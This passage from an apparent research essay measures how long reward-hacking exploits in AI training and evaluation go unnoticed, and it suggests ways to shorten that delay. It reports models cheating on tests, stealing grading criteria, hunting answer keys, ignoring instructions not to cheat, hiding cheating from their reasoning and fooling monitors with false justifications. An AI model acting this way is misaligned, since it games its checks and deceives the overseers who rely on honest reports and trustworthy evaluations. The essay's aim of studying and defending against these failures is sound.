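There is some evidence that a stronger model looks better only until it gets harder work, which is what people usually give it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covers tests from February and March. According to Rogero, the report and another benchmark from the same month both found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. METR also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a task set called MirrorCode, sometimes with elaborate methods for stealing the scoring criteria from the test software. Models in the report reasoned explicitly about fooling the grader, and some ignored instructions not to cheat.

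Capability is not the only influence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks at least sometimes, with no clear trend by capability. AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. Anthropic's results support this conclusion. In a simulated copy of the company's worst test incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

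None of these figures measures a delay, and a higher rate of cheating can shorten the delay. Under the earlier formula, a monitor's flags stand out after one twenty-fifth as many training steps when an exploit appears in 5% of rollouts as when it appears in 1%. The longest delays are more likely with a model that cheats rarely and skillfully.

### Whether capability lengthens the delay

More capable models can cheat in ways that are harder to recognise. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to monitor rollouts they knew contained cheating. The weaker monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, caught 86–89% of the cheating on short programming puzzles but only 42–50% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. One model fooled even the stronger monitor, Claude Opus 4, by justifying a wrong answer as "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work.

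By the same formula, if the false alarm rate stays at 2.2%, a drop in the detection rate from about 87% to about 46% means the flags need nearly four times as many training steps to stand out. Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65% on the larger tasks, which would cut the increase to about a factor of two. So harder tasks lengthened the delay and a better monitor roughly halved it, at least with these two models from 2025.

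Zhao and colleagues argue that coding agents already write more code than developers can review, leaving tests as the only check. In spring 2026, Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up with new training environments. A commenter on *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* pointed out in 2025 that people could still spot most exploits with enough effort because models were not yet far better than people at coding. Exploits become harder for people to spot as models improve.

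Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering questions that required web research, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. This cheating left traces, but a model that used the same knowledge to behave well during tests would be harder to catch, because planned tests would not reveal its exploitation.

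Monitoring models' written reasoning is the most promising way to shorten the delays. The essay on sophisticated reward hacking argues that systems used to find exploits by accident, whereas recent models often plan them. A plan can appear in the chain of thought, where a monitor may see it before the model acts. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which Rogero quotes, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would therefore miss at least 28%, and perhaps many more, since the models often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

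AISI is less optimistic. Models in its tests often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Opus 4.7, which chooses how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote anything before the action that broke the rules. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Future designs could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI is using one such technique, called recurrent depth.

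Developers may also notice severe exploits sooner because the exploits break things, as when OpenAI's agents overloaded a server, but by then the damage has been done.

The dated cases do not show how greater capability affects the delay. Anthropic caught one exploit late in training in early 2025, and a year later, with much more capable models, it caught two within three days. OpenAI's delays over the same period were a few days, then about four months, then 73 days. These exploits differ too much for either sequence to show a trend. Most likely, better monitors are shortening the delay for exploits that look like cheating, while greater capability is lengthening it for exploits that look like good work. Anthropic expects monitoring to become harder as models advance.

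### Days, training steps and agent actions

The delays so far have lasted days or months. A day of training or testing now contains far more activity than it did when Ofria ran Avida or OpenAI trained the boat, so a delay of the same length can do more harm.

For an exploit in training, a better measure of harm is the number of times that training rewarded it before anyone understood it:

$$R = \sum_{t=\text{onset}}^{\text{recognition}} n_t \, h_t$$

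where $n_t$ is the number of rollouts at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the share that contain the exploit. The larger SimHack runs took about 386 steps a day. With 256 rollouts per step and an exploit in 5% of them, a three-day delay allows nearly 15,000 rewarded exploits. If the developer doubles its computing power and runs twice as many steps per day, three days allow nearly 30,000.

For agents that can affect the outside world, actions are the more natural unit for measuring delay. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents sent 70,000 messages on their improvised board. If they sent them all in the six days from 8 July, when they set up the new board, to 13 July, they averaged one about every seven seconds. At that rate, they could still send about 240 messages within the 30 minutes that OpenAI has set as its new target for alerting staff. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)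 reports that agents given very large amounts of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident, so the number of actions per task is probably rising as well.

Anthropic's incidents show that a model may act for only a small part of the time its behavior goes unnoticed. Nobody knew about the incidents for months, but each run ended after 10 to 34 hours. Even a one-day delay, however, would have been too long to prevent the harm. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that 15 real systems downloaded a malicious package that was online for only an hour.

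Counts of steps and actions can't replace dates, however. Developers rarely publish how many steps they run, and a step at one company may contain a hundred times as many rollouts as a step at another. Some consequences also depend on the calendar rather than the number of steps. The goblins reached GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. Published accounts should ideally give both the dates and the number of rewarded exploits or agent actions between them.

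As training speeds up, a growing share of the rewarded exploits will occur between signal and recognition, even if that period lasts the same number of days. An automatic monitor gets its evidence from rollouts, so if training runs twice as fast and the monitor keeps up, it gets the same evidence in half the time. People still need days to investigate a flag, hold a meeting and decide to stop a run.

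### Measures that could shorten each part

These measures could bring the first signal sooner, with the best supported first:

1. *A second score that training never uses.* In several experiments, hidden tests or an exact check separated exploits from honest work without anyone reading rollouts. This works only where a reliable second check exists, which rules out most writing and advice.
2. *Monitors that read training rollouts, including the actions.* These have support both from tests with known exploits and from real training runs at Anthropic. They do worse on long tasks and unfamiliar exploits.
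3. *Regular searches of stored records, including those from tests.* Anthropic's search found three incidents almost at once but missed a fourth, and nobody has measured how much routine searches would shorten the typical delay.
4. *A way for the model to report a broken task.* When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and call for a human, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. A developer could count these reports to find flawed environments, but the experiment did not test that.
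5. *Deliberately exploitable tasks and automated audits.* Both have worked in the laboratory, with results that varied greatly between models and between behaviours.
6. *Comparing each model's outputs with its predecessor's.* This would probably have caught the goblins, but no developer has published a test of how soon it finds a real exploit.

The evidence on getting from a signal to recognition is much thinner:

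1. *Stopping first and investigating afterwards.* AISI did this after its alert, whereas OpenAI let a run continue in June and took another 23 days to understand what its agents were doing. This is a comparison of only two incidents, and AISI had far fewer runs to stop.
2. *Testing the suspected cause directly.* OpenAI's comparison of reward scores pointed to the Nerdy reward at once, after months without an explanation. The method is cheap, but its record consists of one case.
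3. *Giving one team responsibility for signs from everywhere in the company.* A single team might well have connected OpenAI's warnings from May, June and early July, but no case shows such a team succeeding.
4. *Fewer false alarms and more reviewers.* The arithmetic of queues supports this, and so does Anthropic's backlog. Anthropic has not published waiting times from before and after its overhaul.

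Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on the time from signal to recognition, although it was the longer part of the delay in about half of the cases where the two parts can be compared. A developer could run one as a drill by planting a harmless exploit in a training environment on a recorded date without telling the staff who handle the flags. Repeated drills would show how long people take to act. They would also provide exact onset dates and a list of the exploits that nobody noticed, both of which are missing from the public record.
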